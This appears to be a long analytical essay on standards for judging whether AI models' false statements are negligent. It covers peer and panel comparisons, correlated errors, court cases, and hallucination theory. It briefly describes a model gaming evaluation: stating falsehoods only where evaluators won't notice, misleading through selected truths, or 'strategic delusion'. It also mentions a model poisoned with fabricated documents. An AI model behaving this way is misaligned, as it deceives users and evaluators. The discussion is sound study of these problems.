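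People already face a version of this problem with human experts. A patient can't check a surgeon's opinion, so she goes by qualifications, past results and what other surgeons say. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that we similarly have to decide which AI systems, which he calls "pseudoexperts", to rely on. A good track record can make it reasonable for a person to believe a model, but it doesn't show whether the model's own belief was reasonable in a particular case, since even the best surgeon is sometimes careless.

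The law's treatment of expertise suggests how to judge such a case. Holmes wrote that an intelligent and prudent man is answerable when he fails to use the foresight he is capable of. A specialist's careless mistake isn't excused because a layperson would have made it too. Likewise, if a model knows more about drug interactions than any pharmacist, its careless mistakes should not be excused because pharmacists would make them. The model needs to be compared with something that has similar knowledge, which on this subject can only be another model or the same model on another attempt.

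## Other models, and the model itself, as the standard

In 2021, researchers proposed rules about what AI systems may say, including a way to judge a system's statements by comparing the system with others.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) seeks a standard that outsiders can check. It considers requiring honesty, meaning that a system never states what it doesn't believe. But it may be impossible to find out what a system believes, and a developer could exploit this by building one that is especially hard to interpret. An honesty rule also gives systems an incentive to believe falsehoods. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating a certain falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls "strategic delusion". The paper therefore judges what a system states and ignores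 what it believes.

A ban on all falsehoods would not work, because nobody always knows what is false. *Truthful AI* instead proposes a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that meet two conditions. A *ground truth process* must first find that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators must then find that an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

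Experts, a prediction market, or a group of people working with AI tools could run the ground truth process. They would use everything known about the matter, including facts discovered after the system made its statement. The acceptable risk of falsehood depends on the context and on how confidently the system made the claim, so a claim that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system presented it as certain. On questions that divide informed people, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, the evaluators could fail a flat assertion and pass a hedged one. Even the statement that the earth seems flat could pass if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees.

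A system can give a probability and still be making a very confident claim, as it would if it said it had considered all the evidence and found God exactly 72 per cent likely to exist. The evaluators could fail it whether they thought the figure too high or too low.

Whether a falsehood was negligent depends on the information the system had or could easily have looked up, how well contemporary AI can understand the topic, and the standards of evidence that suit the subject. If the developer should have given the system a document and didn't, the developer may be as responsible as if the system had made the statement with access to the document.

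Judging a system against what AI systems in general can do at the time makes no allowance for a system that is worse than the rest. Evans and colleagues reject such an allowance because it would reward unscrupulous companies for deploying systems that are weak, or seem to be. The court in Menlove's case also refused to allow for poor judgement, but the argument is stronger for AI because a company chooses which system to release, whereas Menlove didn't choose his intelligence.

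This is less harsh on weak systems than it sounds, because a system that doesn't know the answer can decline to give one or admit that it is unsure. But weak systems may lack the ability to recognise when they should do this.

Evans and colleagues also disregard why a system made a statement. They judge a random slip, a sales trick and a myth picked up from the web the same way. This makes their standard easier to enforce but less useful for finding out what is wrong with a system.

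### Asking similar systems the same question

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a falsehood was negligent. The first is to compare the AI system with others built for similar purposes. In their example, a system that sells hats tells a customer that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part called UVB. Evaluators then ask the other systems about the hats in a situation as similar as possible. If almost all of them give a significantly more truthful answer, which could be "I don't know", the original claim was negligent.

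Suppose the shop's data sheet says the hats block UVB, and the evaluators give it to 20 other shop assistants. Seventeen say the hats block UVB, two say they don't know and one repeats the false claim. Since 19 out of 20 did better, the hat-seller was negligent. If the data sheet had said "blocks 98 per cent of ultraviolet light", most of the 20 would probably have repeated this. The evaluators would then excuse the system and blame the shop for supplying a false sheet.

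Instructions are harder to deal with. If the shop told its assistant to sell as many hats as possible, the evaluators could give the other systems the same instruction, but those systems might then exaggerate too. Without the instruction, the other systems would not be in the same situation as the assistant. Evans and colleagues recognise that systems with similar incentives may make similar false statements, and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison. They add that this would be expensive in many fields, and that it would be hard to decide how far the system should put truthfulness before selling hats.

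### A panel of benchmark systems

In the second procedure, the evaluators give every statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. A clear claim's score is the probability that it is true. An ambiguous claim's score is an average over its possible meanings, weighted by the share of listeners who would understand it each way. For example, Mount Everest is the tallest mountain but not the largest by volume. If 90 per cent of listeners would take "the biggest mountain" to mean the tallest and the rest would take it to mean the largest by volume, the claim that Everest is the biggest scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

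The evaluators then train a panel of AI systems to predict these scores. The panel should represent a wide variety of methods, with enough computing resources to make it a fair benchmark and no more. If *g* is the evaluators' score, *b* is the panel's combined score and *t* is a threshold, a statement is negligent when

g < t and b < t.

The table applies this rule to four invented claims about hats, using a threshold of 0.3 and the average score from a panel of five systems.

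| Claim | Evaluators | Panel members | Panel average | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks almost all ultraviolet light | 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Contains no harmful dye | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70 | No |
| Keeps its shape in the wash | 0.85 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| Is fully waterproof | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.36 | No |

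The claim about dye is probably false, but the panel could not have known this because only a later laboratory test revealed it. The panel doubted the claim about washing, but the evaluators think it is probably true. The waterproofing claim does not count as negligent, because two panel members were badly wrong and their scores raised the average. It would count as negligent if the evaluators used the median score of 0.15 instead. Evans and colleagues do not specify how to combine the scores.

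Evans and colleagues make an exception for any stated probability that lies between the evaluators' figure and the panel's. Suppose the hat-seller says there is a 60 per cent chance that a parcel will arrive by Friday, while the evaluators put the chance at 90 per cent and the panel puts it at 30 per cent. If both fail any figure more than 20 points from their own, both fail the hat-seller's statement. But the hat-seller came closer to the evaluators than the panel did, and it would be perverse to call a system negligent for beating the benchmark. A figure of 5 per cent would not be exempt, because it is further from the evaluators' figure than the panel's is.

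The panel only has to rate claims, not do the job of the system being judged, so evaluators could use it in many fields without adapting it to each one. But scoring single statements consistently may be harder than saying which of two statements is more accurate. Evaluators also decide how much ability the "fair benchmark" demands when they choose how much computing time the panel gets, because a panel with more time will recognise more falsehoods.

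### When models make the same mistakes

Both procedures rest on the assumption that if an error was avoidable, other systems would usually avoid it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For another set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

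Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models with different makers and designs. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they rejected when their own were wrong. A panel of benchmark systems could make the same misjudgements. The ground truth process protects a system that is right where the panel is wrong, but the rule does not catch a falsehood that the panel believes.

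Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern in 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since each question had only three wrong options. The effect on voting is clearer, since the majority answer of all 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent.

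At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. I don't think this follows. If 15 models each guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 98.7 per cent. One correct answer among many systems is therefore weak evidence that the others could have avoided the mistake. Evans and colleagues sensibly require that *almost all* comparable systems do better, although this excuses more errors. For example, it would excuse a wrong answer on any of the 22 questions that only one to three models got right.

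Every model failed the same five questions, but only two of these failures seem to reflect weaknesses in the models. On those two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above", and models tended to choose something more specific. Of the other three questions, one depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of legal doctrine.

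The panel's task is closer to judging than to answering questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. They measured how much independent information a group of *n* judges provides with the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the formula gives *n*. If every judge makes exactly the same errors, ρ is 1 and the formula gives 1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, ρ was 0.56 on one dataset. The three therefore counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten older and smaller judges, made by running five models with two prompts each, counted as about 3.5.

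Some questions may be hard for every model, so Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the smaller models' errors to measure it. The correlation among leading models hardly changed on that dataset, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. Combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the effective number to 3.8, which supports building a panel from varied systems. Despite this greater independence, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

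Shared training text is one plausible cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models about the features of 300 writing systems and reports that all four families' answers differed from the true frequencies of these features in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The four have different makers and designs, but all learned from the same web.

Averaging also fails to remove a bias that the models share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events, and their probabilities were too high by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still give probabilities that were 11 points too high. Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, but this overstates how much they share mistakes, because he measures error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or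 1, from the forecast, so each event's outcome enters every model's error. Even if two forecasters knew nothing about the events and answered 50 per cent to every question, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

Agreement between models can still be informative when their wrong answers differ. If ten models solve an arithmetic problem and six give the same answer, that answer is probably right, because there are many possible wrong answers and little reason for six models to pick the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes when this works and uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer. No method that uses only agreement can detect such shared errors.

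When all models make the same error, it is hard to tell whether the error is negligent, because shared errors can arise in very different ways. The models may all have learned a falsehood that no available source contradicted, and then it is fair to excuse them. Or they may all have had access to the correct information, but every developer used a training method that led the models to ignore it. Comparing the models with each other gives the same result in both cases. English judges considered a similar problem in medicine in *Bolitho* and decided that a whole body of experts could be unreasonable. To reach that verdict about AI systems, an evaluator has to look at the evidence those systems had.

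### New subjects and rising standards

The first system to do a new kind of task has no peers to compare it with. Evans and colleagues accept that their first procedure may also fail where one type of system dominates a market. The panel works better in such cases because its members only need to understand a claim well enough to score it. But if nobody has trained any other system on a new kind of medical scan, the panel may not understand claims about the scan.

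When a system has peers, Evans and colleagues want evaluators to update the comparison group as technology advances, so that the standard rises by default. Evaluators can also raise the threshold *t*. A statement is judged by what was feasible when the system made it, so an error from 2023 does not become negligent because models in 2026 would avoid it. But a company that still uses its 2023 model in 2026 has to meet the 2026 standard, much as a doctor has to keep up with medicine.

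A rising standard makes it hard to compare rates of negligence over time. Suppose a company's models make 100 false statements per thousand in one year and 50 per thousand the next. In the first year, the comparison systems would have avoided 40 of the 100. In the second year, better comparison systems would have avoided 40 of the 50. The company has halved its rate of false statements, but its rate of negligent ones is still 40 per thousand.

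### Credible and true

Both procedures compare a statement with the judgments of evaluators and other systems rather than directly with the world, so the result is better described as a measure of *credibility*. The difference matters when developers train systems to pass. A system that states falsehoods only where the evaluators would not notice them scores the same as one that tells the truth, so training on those scores does not favor the truthful system.

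Such a system could also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by selecting true facts that create a wrong impression. And if a system known to be very capable says it has no idea why a bridge collapsed, listeners may wrongly infer that the cause is obscure. The rule that excuses unconfident statements would excuse this.

Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, for example whether a day of independent research would change their minds. This helps only if users think to ask and somebody can check the answers. Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to treat verdicts as provisional and revisit them as new evidence appears.

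The objection is less serious when the aim is to judge whether a claim was reasonable, since a reasonable claim can be false. For that, the evaluators need to be good judges of the evidence. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that human experts with enough time would outperform AI on almost every question, and they warned that this would change. On subjects where it has changed, the evaluators and the panel might both give a score of 0.1 to a true claim that the system had excellent grounds for making, and the claim would then count as negligent under the rule.

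### The care taken by developers

Courts can compare companies as well as statements. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. According to the law firm Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the chatbot falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company without a full trial.

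Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court had three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown recoverable damages. The first reason concerns what a reader should have believed. The ABA Journal notes that the journalist had seen warnings that some of ChatGPT's information might be incorrect.

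The court addressed industry practice when it discussed fault. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the test for negligence was what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience typical of the profession would have done. Walters offered no evidence of what this standard required or that OpenAI had failed to meet it. The court also accepted expert testimony that OpenAI "leads the AI industry in attempting to reduce and avoid mistaken output".

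Leading an industry only shows that a company is careful if the industry's usual practice is a sensible baseline. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that appeals to industry standards raise expensive questions of fact. A court may have to decide which companies belong to the industry, what their standards are, and whether the defendant should have adopted a newer, better method. Goldman also notes that the court in the ChatGPT case rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model makes up.

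The ruling was about OpenAI's care, not whether ChatGPT's belief was unreasonable. To apply the hat-seller test, evaluators would have given other chatbots from 2023 the journalist's request and the same material. If almost all of them had summarised the complaint correctly or declined to summarise it, ChatGPT's statement about Walters would have been a negligent falsehood, however careful OpenAI had been. A reckless developer's model could also make a mistake that no system of its time would have avoided.

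In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that when a computer takes over a person's task, such as driving, and does it more safely, courts should ask whether it acted as a reasonable person would have, rather than how well the manufacturer designed it. Once computers are safer than people at a task, Abbott would reverse the comparison and judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done.

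Abbott's proposal concerns accidents, while Evans and colleagues consider statements and compare AI systems with one another from the start. Under both proposals, the standard rises as machines improve. Abbott's would eventually apply to people too, so a pharmacist who gave a wrong dose could be at fault because a model would have given the right one. If the best models would have made the same mistake, she would have a defence.

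### A model compared with itself

A model that is better than all its peers is hard to judge by comparison with them, because they would make most of its careless mistakes too. One alternative is to ask the model the same question several times. If it gives the right drug dose in nine attempts out of ten, it could have avoided the error in the tenth. This is the closest parallel to a surgeon's lapse of attention. But a model that is usually right has no settled false belief about the dose, so the criticism applies to the one wrong answer rather than to a belief. If the model gives the same wrong dose all ten times, this comparison provides no grounds for criticism, because the model never does better.

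Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, compare a model's errors with its correct answers to other questions. They call an error a delusion if the model makes it with unusually high confidence. For each model and set of questions, they calculate

τ = average confidence over all correct answers.

A wrong answer is a delusion if the model's confidence in it is above τ, the model's average confidence when it is right. Any other wrong answer is an ordinary hallucination. If τ is 0.85, an error with confidence 0.9 is a delusion and one with confidence 0.8 is an ordinary hallucination.

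Xu and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, all now several generations old, on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They measured confidence by token probabilities, by agreement between repeated answers and by asking the model how confident it was. The table shows results for TriviaQA. The last three columns give the percentage of each model's wrong answers that counted as delusions under each confidence measure.

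| Model | Wrong answers (% of all) | Token probability | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 29.8 |

Measured by token probability, about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were delusions, or 7.3 per cent of all its answers. On Natural Questions, these five models got between 39 and 68 per cent of the answers wrong, and delusions made up 24 to 38 per cent of their errors by the same measure.

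The answers were the same for every measure, so the differences across a row come entirely from how the researchers measured confidence. Mistral 7B had the smallest share of delusions of the five models when they measured confidence by agreement, but the largest when they used stated confidence. Anyone who reports that a model is prone to delusion in this sense needs to say which measure they used.

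High rates can also mean that a measure is uninformative. Imagine a model whose stated confidence is 100 per cent for nine answers in ten and 50 per cent for the tenth, whether or not the answer is right. Its average confidence when correct is 95 per cent, and 90 per cent of its errors have higher confidence than that. The test therefore counts those errors as delusions, although the stated confidence has nothing to do with the question. This may have happened with Mistral 7B's stated confidence.

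Xu and colleagues found that delusions were firmer than other errors. When told to refuse questions they did not know the answer to, models were less willing to refuse these, and when asked to reconsider, they were more likely to insist on their answers. Further training to say "I don't know" also removed fewer delusions than other errors. The test therefore picks out a difference in how models behave, but it doesn't show that they are stubbornly resisting good evidence, because a request to reconsider is not in itself evidence of a mistake. A person who is sure of a correct answer would also stand by it.

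The threshold depends on the model's usual confidence, which makes some verdicts strange. One model might have an average confidence of 0.55 when it is right, so an error with confidence 0.6 would count as a delusion. Another with an average of 0.98 when it is right could be wrong with confidence 0.97 and not count as deluded, though most people would find that error harder to excuse.

The two ways of comparing a model with itself can also give opposite results. If a model makes the same error in all ten attempts, measuring agreement will usually classify the error as a delusion, even though it is the kind the model seems least able to avoid. An error made only once in ten attempts will not count as a delusion by that measure, although the model could easily have got the answer right.

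Xu and colleagues also tried having other models check each answer. When three other models all had to approve an answer, Llama 3.1 8B's delusions fell from 7.3 to 1.2 per cent of all questions and its ordinary hallucinations from 21.5 to 1.5 per cent. About 16 per cent of the delusions remained, compared with 7 per cent of the ordinary hallucinations, so the other models were less likely to reject the errors Llama was most confident of. But correct answers also fell, from 69.3 to 31.1 per cent.

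The test measures the model's confidence and ignores its evidence. The reader who trusted a misprinted encyclopedia would count as deluded under this test if she were surer of the misprint than of most things she knew. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities and added wrong answers to the training data. Delusions became more common as the share of wrong answers grew, and they increased faster when the wrong answers agreed with one another. Consistent testimony is a normal reason for confidence, so the model may have had good grounds for some of the errors that this test treats as most delusional.

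## What evidence the model had

Under an evidential standard, a false belief is unreasonable if the holder's evidence did not support it, even if every informed person and every other model would have made the same mistake. To apply this standard to a language model, an evaluator must first decide what counts as the model's evidence, and the verdict can depend entirely on that decision. Take again the model that names a city's old mayor. All the relevant text from before its knowledge cutoff named him, so if that text is the evidence, the belief is very well supported. If the context contains a news page about the election and that page counts too, the evidence no longer supports the belief. If the evidence includes whatever a search would have found, the belief is unreasonable because of a page the model never received. And if the model's own earlier answers count, naming the old mayor three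 times gives it more reason to name him a fourth time.

### Bad testimony in the training text

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine and distant countries from other people. A child whose parents, teachers and books all repeat the same mistake has good reason to believe it. A model that repeats a common error from its training text seems to be in a similar position.

Philosophers have a more extreme version of this case. In the 1980s, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen imagined a thinker whose experiences are exactly like yours, except that a demon produces them. She believes there is a table in front of her, and there isn't. Her senses are completely unreliable, so reliabilism in its simplest form implies that she isn't justified in believing anything she seems to see. Yet she draws the same conclusions as you from the same experiences, and it seems odd that you should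 be justified and she should not. This is the *new evil demon problem*. (The old one, from Descartes, is how you can know that you are not the victim yourself.)

Externalists, who think justification depends partly on facts the thinker may be unaware of, have more than one reply. Alvin Goldman once proposed judging a process by how reliable it would be in the kind of world we believe we live in, which makes the victim's beliefs justified. Timothy Williamson holds that they are unjustified but that she has an excellent excuse. Buijsman's treatment of Athena among the barn façades is close to Williamson's view.

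Slocum and colleagues trained a Llama model on 40,000 fabricated documents about baking cakes at 450°F. Imagine a twin that learned a true fact from 40,000 genuine documents. Anyone who thinks the demon's victim is as justified as you are should say the same of the two models. On Goldman's proposal, the deceived model is justified too, because learning from thousands of documents that agree is a reliable process in the world as we take it to be. On Williamson's view, only the twin is justified, but the deceived model has an excuse. The two views have much the same implications for someone deciding whether to criticise the model, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the documents. A cook deciding whether to follow the recipe, however, needs to know whether the process was in fact reliable.

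But Llama also had evidence against the false claim. Its original training text had given the usual 350°F, and the model could still recall this advice. The 40,000 documents deserved less weight than their number suggests, because one language model wrote them all on request and they were not independent sources. Llama had little chance of noticing this, except perhaps from the documents' unusual style.

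Ordinary myths raise the same problem. Many web pages that link knuckle-cracking to arthritis probably copied the claim from one another, while medical sources contradict it. Counting pages might favour the myth even where assessing the sources would favour the doctors. The philosopher Michele Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that when nobody can check a claim directly, it matters who makes it and whether it goes against their interests. An environmental organisation's concession that nuclear energy has a benefit is better evidence than the same point from a nuclear company, provided the concession is genuine. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both kinds of source, not for deciding which to believe. However, predicting them well requires learning who tends to say what, and the model could use that knowledge to judge how much weight to give each source.

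Current models react to sources, though not always appropriately. Loi reports that GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument 0.639 on average when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.359 when the same text was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A source can affect how far we should trust a claim we can't check, but it doesn't make an argument's reasoning stronger or weaker.

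A fair compromise between excluding the training text and counting all of it is to count what the model has retained, meaning what it can still produce or recognise when a tester asks in several different ways. If an evaluator excludes the text altogether, a model answering from memory has no support for any belief, even that Paris is the capital of France. Counting all of it makes the model answerable for every sentence, including a date that appeared in a single obituary. We don't hold people to that standard, since they can forget much of what they read, and where they learned most of what they know, without becoming unreasonable.

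### Facts that the training text barely mentions

A model can also make mistakes when every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. There is no rule for working out what she ate, whereas anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it.

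The proof is about *base models*, which have only been pretrained. It assumes the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that it generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. Real text includes facts that were not in the training sample, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements it was not trained on.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often further text would contain a fact missing from the training text. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird will be of a new species is then about 20 per cent. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how often further text would contain a new one. The model therefore has to produce statements that aren't in its training text at about this rate.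 But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they showed that with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

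Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training text, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Suppose a model learns from 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/m is about 0.005, and the term with N is about 0.015. Subtracting both from s shows that a perfectly calibrated base model will get at least 18 per cent of birthday questions wrong. A rougher argument gives nearly the same figure. About 20 per cent of the questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which gives an error rate of 19.9 per cent. The minimum comes from errors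 about these unseen people, and the birthdays that appeared once only help to estimate how many such people there are.

A base model learns to give answers, rather than express ignorance, as often as the writers of its training text did. Someone who writes about a person's birthday usually knows the date, so the model learns to give a date even when it lacks the knowledge that made this sensible for the writers.

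The floor doesn't apply to facts that appear repeatedly or follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications are mentioned in several places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although it may do so for other reasons, such as limited capacity. The same is probably true of the court cases that ChatGPT made up for the two Manhattan lawyers, since real cases tend to appear in other documents that cite them.

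A model can make errors even when the text it is given contains the evidence it needs. Kalai and colleagues describe an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "She" is too far back. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will get at least half of them wrong. The sentence contains all the evidence needed, so an evaluator applying an evidential standard can't excuse these mistakes as ignorance. The evaluator could excuse them only by allowing for the model's limited ability.

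*Innovation* (2026), a paper on the framework that Kalai and Vempala introduced, defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the range of documents the training text came from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it says something true that Wikipedia leaves out, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's errors. The definition is convenient for a proof, but as a standard of reasonableness it would require only that the model agree with its training text.

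### Why ignorance does not excuse a guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. If the model had never learned the date, its ignorance was excusable, but it still had no good reason to give one. Without information about a person, any given date has about a 1/365 chance of being right, so the evidence fully supports answering "I don't know".

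The error floor doesn't make such answers unavoidable either. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a calculator with a list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it fails their calibration condition because it doesn't imitate how often people state facts. Developers can move a model in this direction after pretraining, and the floor doesn't limit how far. The difficulty is that the model has to detect which answers it lacks. In research that Kalai and colleagues cite, models' activations and inconsistencies between their answers gave some indication of when they were wrong, so this is at least partly feasible.

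Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing largely because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, but makes 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

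Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The model that guessed now scores 76 − 3 × 24 = 4, while the one that admitted ignorance still scores 70.

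A student can reasonably guess in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, because everyone knows that exam answers may be guesses. The same habit is a problem when a parent asks a model about a child's medicine and mistakes its guess for knowledge. The incentives to guess explain the model's behavior and make its developers and the test designers partly responsible, but they don't add to the evidence for the answer.

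### The duty to look things up

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can be unjustified because of evidence the person didn't have but could easily have got. In 1877, W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself into believing that his old ship is safe instead of having it inspected, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought him guilty even if the ship arrived safely. Richard Feldman holds that what you are justified in believing depends only on the evidence you have now. He thinks failing to get more may be careless or even wicked, but is a separate fault. Sanford Goldberg, by contrast, thinks a doctor who hasn't read the journals can be unjustified in a belief because of evidence she should have had.

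Feldman's way of dividing the question is easier to apply for language models. If evaluators counted everything on the web as a model's evidence, they would have to call the model unreasonable for not knowing something on a page that hardly anyone could find. If they ignored what it could have looked up, a developer could protect a model from criticism by training it never to search. Treating the failure to search as a separate fault avoids both results. Evaluators can then say that what the model remembered supported its answer, but that it should have checked before answering.

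A simple rule for when to check is that the expected benefit should exceed the cost:

q · L > c,

where q is the chance that looking would replace a wrong answer with a right one, L is the harm this would prevent, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose the chance is 0.2 and a wrong answer would waste half an hour of the user's time. Looking saves six minutes on average and takes a few seconds, so the model should look. For 3 + 8, *q* is practically zero and there is no reason to search.

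A model can often tell that *q* is high without knowing whether its particular answer is wrong. This is true of questions about rare facts and about things that change, such as mayors, prices and medical guidelines. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis supports consulting a database of facts while writing an answer, even if the developer built the database entirely from the training text, because a model may not retain everything it was trained on. A model without a search tool can't have a duty to search, but it can say that its information may be out of date.

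A model that can search still needs judgement. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search is inconclusive. A search may also return false information, and the model then has to decide whether to believe it.

### When a document contradicts memory

In May 2024, a search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. As Pham and Tran (2026) recount in *Don't Pick a Winner*, both answers were faithful to pages it had retrieved, but one page was a forum joke and the other was satire. Excluding retrieved pages and other context from the model's evidence would prevent such mistakes, but the model could then never learn recent facts, such as who the new mayor is. The context therefore has to count as evidence, but it is difficult to decide how much weight to give it.

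Pham and Tran treat this as a problem in probability. When a document and the model's memory disagree, at most one of them is right. The odds depend on how often each is right in such conflicts, and on any further evidence that separates them. If the two make mistakes independently, and the document is right with probability *c* and memory with probability *m*, the odds in favour of the document are

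c(1 − m) : m(1 − c).

The model described earlier was right about 10 per cent of rare drugs and 95 per cent of common ones. If the hospital's documents are right 90 per cent of the time, then when the model's memory and a document disagree about a rare drug, the odds are 0.81 to 0.01 in favour of the document, so the model should believe it. For a common drug, the odds are 0.095 to 0.045, or about two to one, in favour of memory. It would still be foolish to give the remembered dose without mentioning the conflict, because a mistake could do serious harm.

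No fixed rule for choosing between a document and the model's own memory can be right everywhere. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, always following the document scores 0.8 on average where 90 per cent of documents are right, and −0.4 where only 30 per cent are. Always following memory means ignoring documents even when they are right. Pham and Tran tested thirteen existing methods on questions to which they attached either correct or altered facts. Each method did well with the correct facts or avoided heavy losses with the altered ones, but none did both.

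The size of the disagreement between a model and a document doesn't help to decide which is right. One method, AdaCAD, pushes the model towards the document more strongly the more the document changes its answer. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a wrong document, the average strength of this push was almost the same whether the model could answer the question correctly unaided (0.375) or not (0.367). On the questions it could answer unaided, the model was wrong 70 per cent of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20 per cent when it read the wrong document without AdaCAD.

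A model may also have evidence in its memory that it doesn't use when asked in the usual way. When given a wrong document, Qwen3.5-35B correctly answered only 8 per cent of the questions that it could answer without the document. The figure rose to 67 per cent when Pham and Tran first had it write notes on which of the document's claims it could confirm or contradict.

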